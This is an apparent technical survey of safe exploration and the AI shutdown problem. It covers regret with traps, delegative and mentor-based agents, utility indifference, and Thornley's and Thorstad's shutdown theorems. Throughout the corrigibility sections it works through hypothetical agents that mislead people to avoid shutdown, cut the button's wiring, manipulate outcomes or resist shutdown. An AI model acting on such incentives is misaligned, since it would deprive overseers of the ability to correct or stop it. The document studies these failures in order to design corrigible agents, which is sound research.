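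Now suppose the road gives way in one crossing out of a million. The model's error for that action is 0.000001, but the robot falls with probability 0.1 percent in 1,000 crossings and 63 percent in a million. If the designer corrects the model and repeats the procedure, both ways back from the site can lead to the pit, so the procedure marks the site too. The only policy that never enters the pit is then to wait at the depot forever and earn nothing. If the designer caps the probability of falling instead, the allowed behavior changes much less abruptly, since a cap of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 crossings.

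KL divergence can express the condition for the first guarantee. For a given action, KL(true, model) is infinite if the model omits a possible outcome and finite otherwise, so any finite value is enough. Total variation distance doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Neural networks usually give every outcome some probability, so they omit no real transition. But the procedure then marks every state, because every action might lead to the pit. The designer has to decide which probabilities to treat as zero, and may remove a real transition.

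### The constant-support condition

A robust MDP gives each action a set of possible distributions over next states, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case over those sets. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study robust MDPs without discounting. Their constant-support condition requires all distributions in an action's set to allow exactly the same next states, so only the probabilities of those states can be uncertain.

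A small error in a model's transition probabilities can cause a large error in the predicted chance of reaching a goal. In one example from the literature, an agent at each step reaches a goal with probability p and a dead end with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. Its chance of ever reaching the goal is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p). This is 0.91 at p = 0.1 and 0.999 at p = 0.001, but at p = 0 the agent never moves and the chance is 0.

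Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that values change continuously with the transition probabilities unless a change adds or removes a transition and so alters which states the agent can reach. Constant support, which requires all models in an uncertainty set to allow the same transitions, rules out such changes. If the sets are also closed, a best policy exists, and their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds that converge to its value. Their program solves problems with a million states in under a minute.

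The delivery robot meets the condition if the road's chance of collapse is between one in a billion and one in a million. But with any chance in that range, a robot that crosses forever eventually falls, so its worst-case average reward is 0 whether it takes the road or the bridge. Without discounting or a limit on the number of crossings, the planner rates the road no better than the bridge.

The condition also doesn't ensure that the sets contain the true distributions. Suppose the designer estimates the sets from recorded crossings in which the road never collapsed. If a set contains the distributions with a small KL divergence from the observed frequencies, none of them allows a collapse, because one that did would have infinite divergence. The set has constant support and the planner's calculation is exact, but the planner wrongly concludes that the robot never falls.

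Meggendorfer and colleagues consider the condition natural when engineers know how a system behaves and are uncertain only about the probabilities. They show that a known lower bound on every positive transition probability, which also restored continuity for average reward, is enough too. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the chance that a possible collapse never occurs in 10,000 crossings is at most about 0.005 percent.

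### Two worlds with different fatal actions

An agent that must learn which transitions are possible faces a harder problem, because it may discover a trap only by entering it. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B at every step and earns 1 per step until it enters a trap. In one possible world, A is harmless and B ends all reward forever, and in the other, the effects are swapped.

The agent has no data at its first step, so it chooses A with the same probability x in both worlds. It makes the fatal choice with probability 1 − x in the first world and x in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in at least one world the agent loses, on average, half or more of the possible reward, however long it runs. This loss is called regret, and the usual guarantee in learning theory is that regret per step goes to zero. Kosoy uses this pair of worlds to show that no algorithm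 can meet that guarantee in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

An agent that knows one safe action can still lose a constant amount of reward per step. Suppose a safe routine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a lever leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever or to no reward forever. An agent that pulls the lever after t of T steps loses 0.5t by waiting if the lever is good, and 0.5(T − t) by pulling it if the lever is bad. These losses sum to 0.5T for every t, so one of them is at least 0.25T, or a quarter of a point per step on average.

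A Bayesian agent that gives the two worlds nearly equal weight is as sensitive to its prior as the nearly indifferent agent in the previous section, because a tiny change in the weights changes which world it loses everything in.

### What learning theory assumes instead

Algorithms with vanishing regret usually rest on an assumption that removes traps or their cost:

- Episodes end and the agent returns to the start, so no mistake lasts.
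- The agent can get from any state to any other, which makes the MDP "communicating".
- Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the state it is now in, so earlier mistakes do not count.

In the third case, an agent that has fallen into the pit has no further regret, because every policy does equally badly there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

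The second assumption is still standard. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows how to shorten the periods in which a learner tries inferior policies, and it assumes that the diameter is finite. The diameter is the expected number of steps to travel between the two states farthest apart, using the best route. One of the paper's results also requires the learner to know in advance which transitions are possible.

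A pit with an escape probability of one in a million per step satisfies the assumption of finite diameter, but makes the diameter at least a million. Regret bounds that rely on this assumption typically grow with the diameter. With a diameter of a million, a bound of the diameter times √T falls below T, the most an agent can lose in T steps, only after 10^12 steps. As the escape probability shrinks, the bound becomes useless well before the assumption fails, which happens only when the probability reaches zero.

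Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop such assumptions and consider agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible value from wherever they find themselves, in every environment a computer can simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some untried plan is better, so it has to keep trying everything. If an event stays within reach, with at least some fixed probability at recurring opportunities, the agent eventually causes it. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning unable to destroy itself.

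The theorem assumes that no course of action gives nearly maximal reward forever, although Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds for all existing agents of this kind without that assumption. Being "incapacitated" in the theorem's sense can also be harmless. They point out that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The result is alarming only where the means of destruction remain available, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment.

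Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state, so it does not account for traps the agent has already entered.

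### Kosoy's sane adviser

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a bound that accounts for traps. The agent can hand any single decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true, and each describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The adviser must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with at least some fixed probability m. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, introduced this requirement to replace a stronger one, that the optimal action be the adviser's most likely choice.

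At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it delegates to the adviser if any hypothesis it still considers gives the adviser zero probability of taking that action. The true hypothesis is among these hypotheses, and a sane adviser never takes a fatal action, so any action the agent takes without delegating is safe.

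The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise it would keep delegating over remote possibilities. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true, which limits the expected number of delegations to about ln N/(ηm), up to a constant factor. With N = 100 and m = 0.1, a threshold of 0.001 limits the chance of discarding the truth to about 10 percent and the expected number of delegations to about 46,000, ignoring the constant factor. A threshold of 0.0001 changes these limits to about 1 percent and 460,000.

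With the best threshold, the agent's loss as a share of the best value shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. Making the effective horizon 10,000 times as long therefore makes the loss 10 times smaller, but requires about 10 times as many delegations. The loss bound also grows like N^1.5. For N = 100, m = 0.1 and two actions, a loss of 10 percent requires an effective horizon of more than 10^17 steps if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but MIRI acknowledged in its summary that the models still rely on many unrealistic simplifications.

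A small error by the adviser can remove the guarantee completely. Suppose the delivery robot's adviser takes the bridge one time in a billion. The true hypothesis then gives the bridge a positive probability, so the bridge passes the check. If the agent draws a mistaken hypothesis in which the bridge is the better route, it takes the bridge without asking. The check depends on whether the adviser's probability is exactly zero, so even an arbitrarily small error can break the guarantee.

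The designer could add a margin by counting an action as safe only if every hypothesis gives the adviser a probability above, say, 0.01 of taking it. If the adviser takes fatal actions less than 1 percent of the time, none of them would pass, while an optimal action that the adviser takes at least 10 percent of the time would still pass under the true hypothesis. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this rule. The adviser's mistakes would also add up over delegations, but at a risk of one in a billion each, 46,000 delegations carry a total risk of about 0.005 percent.

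Violating the other half of the sanity condition does less harm. If the adviser never takes the best action, the agent may never learn that this action is safe, and it then loses reward without entering a trap.

The theorem also gives no protection if the true environment and adviser are missing from the N hypotheses. If the adviser sometimes uses the bridge under every hypothesis, the agent never asks about it, even if the real adviser always avoids it. The agent may also observe something that is impossible under all its hypotheses, which leaves its beliefs undefined. Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything then, such as starting again from equal weights, because in her setting this happens only after the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. When the hypotheses might be incomplete, such an observation proves that they are, and the agent could hand over control permanently.

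### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal Bayesian agent that keeps a set of its most plausible world models and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. A parameter controls the agent's pessimism by setting the size of the set. The method requires neither a finite list of hypotheses nor a designer who can name the traps. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the model class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of not causing unprecedented events. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes defers to a mentor. Its probability of deferring goes to zero, and its value in the limit is at least the mentor's.

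The proof uses the same kind of construction as the theorem about the Bayesian imitator. For any model that fits the data and any new event, such as a robot entering a certain room, there is a second model that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. The weight of the second model relative to the first stays the same until the event. If the second model is in the agent's set, any policy that would certainly cause the event at once has a worst-case value near zero, so the agent prefers almost any other policy.

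Suppose the agent adds models to its set from the most plausible down until their combined weight reaches β. A model with weight w is certain to be in the set if β is above 1 − w. If the event and its consequences take 20 bits to describe and the original model has nearly all the weight, w is about one in a million, so β must exceed about 0.999999. A higher β protects against events that are harder to describe but also makes the agent more reluctant to act without the mentor.

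A small error in the weights can therefore remove the protection. Suppose the second model has a weight of 0.0011 and β is 0.999, so the set must include it. If the agent's approximation lowers that weight to 0.0009, the set's total weight can reach 0.999 without the model, and the agent may then have no reason to avoid the event. With β at 0.9999, the set must still include the model after the same error, because its weight is nine times the 0.0001 that the set can leave out.

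If the model class does not contain the second model, no value of β helps. The class must include a model that can recognize the event, which is why Cohen and Hutter state their assumption in terms of the time and memory the models may use.

A mentor's mistake weakens the guarantee in a different way. Once the mentor has caused an event, it is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't protect against it happening again. If the mentor carelessly enters a dangerous room once, the agent may treat entering it as an ordinary option, even if the mentor would do so only once in a thousand days. The 2026 *Golden Handcuffs* agent has the same limitation.

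### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the truth and a way to compute with it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step the agent can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the risk of its actions. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

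The local generalization assumption concerns using an action the mentor would choose in one situation in a different situation. Compared with the mentor's own choice in the second situation, this changes the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The assumption limits how much the probability changes and doesn't require any transition to be impossible.

The assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the agent has two actions. In each section one action is safe, and the other's risk of catastrophe rises from 0 at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that acts a million times and asks a mentor for help 1,000 times gets no help in at least 90 percent of the sections. It has to guess there, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times,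 at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to 1.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard learner could learn if catastrophe were impossible. Some classes also require a density-ratio bound, meaning that no situation can be too much more likely than it is under a fixed baseline distribution. The algorithm runs a standard learner that predicts the mentor's choice. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for an earlier situation within a threshold distance in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If there is none, it asks the mentor.

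The learner limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each disagreement can add. In the 2025 version, if one number describes a situation and the agent acts 100 million times, the agent disagrees about 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. With L = 1 and a threshold of 0.0001, each disagreement adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. The total added risk is about 1 percent, and the agent asks the mentor on about 1 percent of steps.

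The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions affect later states and who never get a reset. If the agent's added chance of leaving the mentor's path is 1 percent over the whole run, it loses at most about 1 percent of the total reward compared with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with traps and infinitely many states. They believe this may be the first such guarantee, and it answers a question the 2024 paper left open.

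The number of questions the agent has to ask rises steeply with the number of features, n, needed to describe a situation, because the questions have to cover an n-dimensional space. The table leaves out constants, so the real numbers can be larger.

| Features n | Share of steps with questions after a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
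| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that initial data would greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. The algorithm only matches the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre adviser. However, Kosoy's agent needs a finite number of states.

Their guarantee tolerates an imperfect mentor better than Kosoy's does. If the mentor's policy has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole run, the agent's chance is at most 1 percent plus the added risk. But the mentor must follow a fixed policy from the known class. A mentor who usually avoids the bridge but once chooses it by mistake violates this requirement, and the algorithm stores that choice. From then on, the agent treats the bridge as familiar in every state within the threshold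 distance and takes it without asking whenever the learner proposes it. If no policy in the class matches the mentor exactly, the usual bounds on the number of disagreements are also too weak for the 2025 proof.

If the agent underestimates every distance between situations by up to a factor of 2, the harm from each disagreement at most doubles, so the guarantee weakens in proportion. But if it treats a new and dangerous situation as identical to a familiar one, nothing limits the harm. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would be too small. The agent needs a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar situations, and the 2025 paper describes perfect detection of them as a major open problem.

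## Utility indifference: acceptance of shutdown by exact balance

The agents in the previous section hand control to a person because their designers gave them a rule for doing so. An agent that simply maximizes expected utility has no such rule. It usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can achieve little afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask whether a utility function can remove this reason. They want an agent that

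- shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button;
- has no incentive to prevent a press;
- has no incentive to cause one;
- builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if these also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. The utility function N represents the normal goal, which the designers do not fully trust, and a second function, S, rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use S if the button is pressed and N otherwise.

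Suppose an agent gets utility 1 from its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button. People will press it with probability 0.6, but the agent can lower this to 0.1 by misleading them. If shutting down is worth 0.5, misleading them raises the agent's expected utility from 0.70 to 0.95. If shutting down is worth 1.5, the agent gains by getting people to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if the utility of shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. An agent that wants a press could be very dangerous, they argue, because if it cannot reach the button, it may do harm so that people press it. *Corrigibility* gives the value that removes both incentives, which is 1 in this example.

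*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, from Martin and colleagues, in which the payoff for shutdown is too high. Every reward is negative except at shutdown, where it is zero, so the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. This agent is fairly safe but does no useful work.

A fixed payoff for shutting down also cannot stay balanced against the value of continuing. If the agent wins a lottery, continuing becomes more valuable but the shutdown payoff stays the same, so the agent gains a reason to protect itself from shutdown.

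### The compensating term

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a payoff that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, v(a) is the expected value of N after the first action a if nobody presses the button, and w(a) is the expected value of S if someone does. After a press, the agent receives S plus a compensating term:

f(a) = v(a) − w(a)

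The agent can no longer change this term once someone has pressed the button, so its best final action is still to shut down. Let p(a) be the probability of a press after action a. The expected utility of a is then

[1 − p(a)] v(a) + p(a) [w(a) + f(a)] = v(a)

The probability of a press cancels out, so the agent chooses the action with the highest v(a) and will not give up any of that value to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues N and is certain that nobody will press it.

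### An error in the term

Now suppose the compensating term is too high by d for every action, or too low if d is negative. The expected utility of a becomes v(a) + d × p(a). An act that shifts the probability of a press by s in the direction the error favours adds |d| × s to the second term, so the agent takes it if it lowers v by less than that. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.5, the second term rises by 0.01, so the agent interferes if doing so lowers v by 0.005 but not if it lowers v by 0.02.

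| Error d | Value of shifting the probability by 0.5 | Interferes if free? | Interferes at a cost of 0.005? | Interferes at a cost of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Indifferent | No | No |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strength of the incentive to interfere changes continuously with d, but the agent's choice to interfere can change abruptly. If interference always loses the agent at least c in utility, any error below c is harmless, because s cannot exceed 1. If interference loses it nothing, no nonzero error is small enough to be harmless. Soares and colleagues make the same point about the fixed payoff, which has to be closer to the exact value when manipulation loses the agent less utility.

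Even an exact balancing term gives the agent no reason to leave the shutdown button alone. If the cheapest route for a new cable runs through the button's wiring, a perfectly indifferent agent cuts the wiring to avoid paying for a detour.

The size of d depends on where the term comes from. If the agent computes the term from the same estimates it uses to choose its actions, the errors cancel, and the agent is balanced by its own estimates even if they are badly wrong. The errors may not cancel if a separate network supplies the term, or if the agent computed it before learning something new. The term is a difference between two expected values, so if each can be off by B, d can reach 2B. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a transition error of 0.0001, the simulation lemma allows a B of 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 100. An act that shifts the probability of a press by 0.5 could then be worth almost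 1 percent of the total value.

Soares discussed this weakness in his online announcement of the paper, *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014). A reader asked whether an agent that could not compute the expected values exactly would make systematic errors that led to pathological behaviour. Soares replied that the dependence on one agent's expectations was "weird/brittle". A second agent with the same utility function, with the first agent's expectations built in, would probably try to exploit the places where those expectations were known to be wrong. An agent that keeps learning is in the second agent's position if its compensating term still reflects its earlier beliefs.

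Errors can also differ between actions. Suppose the compensation term is 0.02 too high for one action and 0.02 too low for another, and the probability of a press is 0.5 after either. The agent then favours the first action by 0.02, although neither affects the button. A planner that compares thousands of actions will tend to pick one for which the term is too high. As with errors in value estimates, a penalty above twice the largest error always deters interference.

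A KL penalty removes the jump, but the agent may still interfere often. Suppose the base policy interferes half the time, the temperature is 0.1, and interfering lowers the agent's utility by 0.005. As d rises from 0 to 0.02, the probability of interference rises smoothly from 48.8 to 51.2 percent, so the agent interferes almost half the time even when the term is exact (d = 0). If the base policy interferes one time in a million, the agent interferes about as rarely, but this is because of the base policy, not the balance.

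### Failures that remain at exact balance

The compensating term also offsets the loss when the agent damages its own shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers N by 0.001, and leaving them running after a press lowers S by 1,000. If the agent skips the work, w falls by 1,000 and the compensating term rises by 1,000, so the agent ends up 0.001 better off. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the damage. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a similar objection by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein to Armstrong's original version. If the agent instead applied whatever term it calculated at each moment, it would not approve of its future self using a different one.

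The term can also make the agent press its own button after bad news, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin landed heads, so v is 10. The agent also receives 10 after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. This failure does not depend on approximation error, because the agent prefers the arm by 5 even at d = 0.

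Other designs do not need balance. One on Arbital gives a fixed weight of 0.75 to the expected value of N if nobody presses the button and 0.25 to the expected value of S if someone does. The agent cannot gain by changing the real probability of a press, so an error in the relative scale of N and S only changes how the agent trades one off against the other. But the agent can still choose the circumstances in which the button is pressed. If an asteroid will hit Earth with probability 0.99, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then always misses in the cases where nobody presses the button, so the agent rates the plan highly.

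Soares and his readers tried replacing "if nobody presses the button" with a causal intervention, in which the agent imagines someone setting the button to "not pressed" without changing anything that happened before. The agent then has no reason to connect the button to an asteroid. Armstrong found a new flaw in this version, which is that someone can offer the agent a deal where it pays 1 now and gets 2 back if the button is not pressed. In the imagined case the agent gains 1, so it accepts, even if it knows that someone will press the button and it will lose its payment. Soares agreed that this version was open to blackmail.

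Some learning algorithms are indifferent to interruptions without any added term. According to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning has this property because it values each state by the best action available there, even if people often interrupt the agent in that state. Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually took next, so it may learn to avoid states where interruptions happen, though a simple change fixes this. Their analysis assumes that the agent cannot reason about or modify itself, so it does not cover an agent's incentive to remove its shutdown button.

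### Indifference and sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, shows that no cleverer term can satisfy everything a designer might want. It considers two conditions on an agent that should be indifferent to some event, such as shutdown, while pursuing a utility function U:

- Weak indifference: if option A has higher expected utility than B when the event happens, and also when it does not, the agent prefers A.
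- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

The post's example is a war between Northland and Southland, which the agent should be indifferent about. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

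| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The pure-bets condition requires an agent that sends the courier to Northland to bet on Southland. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending the courier to Southland with the same bet, since this yields 0.1 more whoever wins. The pure-bets condition now requires it to switch its bet to Northland, and weak indifference requires it to prefer sending the courier back to Northland, so its preferences are circular. The post extends the result to every utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

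This conflict persists under any error below 0.05 in the payoffs, because all four preferences stay in place. The pure-bets condition is fragile, since it covers only options that make the event exactly equally likely. But an agent that turned down good bets because they shifted the probability by 0.0001 would hardly be more useful.

An agent with the exact compensating term is weakly indifferent to shutdown, so it takes absurd bets. For example, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, no matter how likely a press is.

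### Thornley's theorems

The results of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems for a wider class. In the setting of the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects nothing except the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises:

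- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available (Option Set Independence).
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It looks at least one step ahead and evaluates its current actions by what it predicts it will do next.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.
- It does not mind moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
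- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, or to cause one if it has the opposite preference. The premises set no minimum size for the preference, so an advantage of one part in a billion is enough. This is the free interference case in the table of errors above.

A second theorem shows how rarely an agent lacks such a preference. Besides transitivity and Option Set Independence, it assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life X and a long life Y. If we improve Y even slightly, the agent prefers the improved version to Y, and so by transitivity to X. Improving X slightly breaks the indifference in the same way.

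Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts for a given length of life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6. With 1,000 possible numbers of facts, it can lack a preference in at most 1,000 pairs out of a million. The better an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the smaller the share of pairs in which it can lack a preference about shutdown.

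The last theorem covers interference that requires the agent to give up utility. It adds the premises that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of shutdown, and that it is patient, meaning that it will give up some utility now for enough utility later. Such an agent will sometimes sacrifice utility to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. For example, suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether a step without discoveries comes before shutdown. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid shutting down before the second step. More patient agents will give up more, so a loss that deters a short-sighted agent may not deter one patient enough to be useful.

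Designers must violate at least one premise to build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. Armstrong's compensating term violates Option Set Independence. Designers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that this gives much assurance, because the agent may learn to avoid only the methods of interference it encountered in training, or a large enough opportunity may outweigh the dislike.

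### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) instead drops the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. Designers would train the agent to have preferences between possible lives of the same length, counted in steps until shutdown, but none between lives of different lengths. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which people's instructions to an AI system include whether to shut down.

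Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The fact-discovering agent would choose at random between a short life and a long one, whatever the number of facts in each, so it lacks a preference in all 36 pairs.

In practice, an agent seldom chooses between definite lengths, because each of its actions gives some probability to many of them. Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent will not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavour. Thornley derives Neutrality from these conditions, which means that the agent always chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one.

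Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of stopping after one step with 1 paperclip and a 0.1 probability of making 3 over two steps. If it resists, it has a 0.1 probability of stopping after one step with none and a 0.9 probability of making 2 over two steps. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares outcomes of the same length, 1 with 0 after one step and 3 with 2 after two, so it allows shutdown.

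The value of a long life relative to a short one doesn't enter this comparison, so an error in it does no harm. But if the agent's estimates for each length can be off by e, resisting must lower the true value by more than 2e at every length to guarantee that the agent allows shutdown. Thornley argues that resisting almost always uses up some resources, and that people can make it use up more. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Another is an agent that takes surviving its own resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting then looks better given a long life, and Neutrality no longer applies. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after little effort would be even stronger evidence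 of power.

Neutrality also requires that both options give positive probability to the same lengths. Suppose the agent is certain that it will stop after one step if it allows shutdown, but thinks it might continue if it resists. It then lacks a preference and chooses at random, so it sometimes resists. If it instead gives itself a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving after it allows shutdown, the guarantee holds again. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length probability zero, because it could never revise that belief, like the plant agent that ruled out a faulty valve.

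These tiny probabilities can strongly affect the agent's choices. To make agents useful, Thornley adds conditions that lead to a stronger property, Neutrality+. The agent adds up its expected utilities given each possible length of its run, ignoring how likely each length is. In one example, it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits for the $3. This is sensible when the chance of shutdown before the payoff is 1 percent, as in the example. But if a shutdown command has arrived and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it, the totals are still 2 and 3, so it gives up a certain $1 for an expected $0.000003. Designers can scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if some lengths were less likely than others, but they fix those scales in training, and the arrival of a command does not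 change them.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of the paper's examples, honest work earns $1 and theft earns $2, and an agent that is still running afterward earns another $100. Theft leads to shutdown with probability 0.99 and work with probability 0.01. Work earns $100 on average and theft $3, but the agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

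Neutral agents can also manage the news. For example, if a coin toss will decide whether the agent has a chance to earn $3 at its last step, it can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only if the toss is favourable. This raises the average utility of a long life from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves that of a short life at 2. Under Neutrality+, the agent is deterred only if building the robot would lower its utility by more than about 0.42 given each length. Thornley points out that the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, since resisting would not be worthwhile after the toss.

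The impossibility proof applies here too. If length of life depends on whether Northland or Southland wins, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ rates both unhedged bets at 1.0 and both hedged bets at 0.8. So it picks a bet with an expected payoff of 0.1 when 0.8 is available.

Nobody has proved what happens if an agent only roughly lacks these preferences. Designers train agents to lack them by giving less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in environments where the agent cannot remember its earlier choices. By Thornley's definition, an agent that picks the longer life 99 percent of the time lacks a preference just as much as one that picks it half the time. But it is much less obvious that the first agent would refuse to accept a small loss to avoid shutdown. In training such agents, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a separate neutrality score that does distinguish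 the two. It measures the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit for the even split and 0.08 bits for the 99 percent split.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proofs but doubts that they show it is hard to shut down an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and a request can change that preference. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that prefers to eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so it may make an agent that wanted to keep running want to stop, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind ignoring a request, which violates the premise that the agent doesn't care about interference itself.

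Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks such imperfect agents are still far from ones that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This affects how often an agent is near the knife edge, but the knife edge exists either way. An agent that gives great weight to the request accepts shutdown with a margin, but one that is confident the request is a mistake may not.

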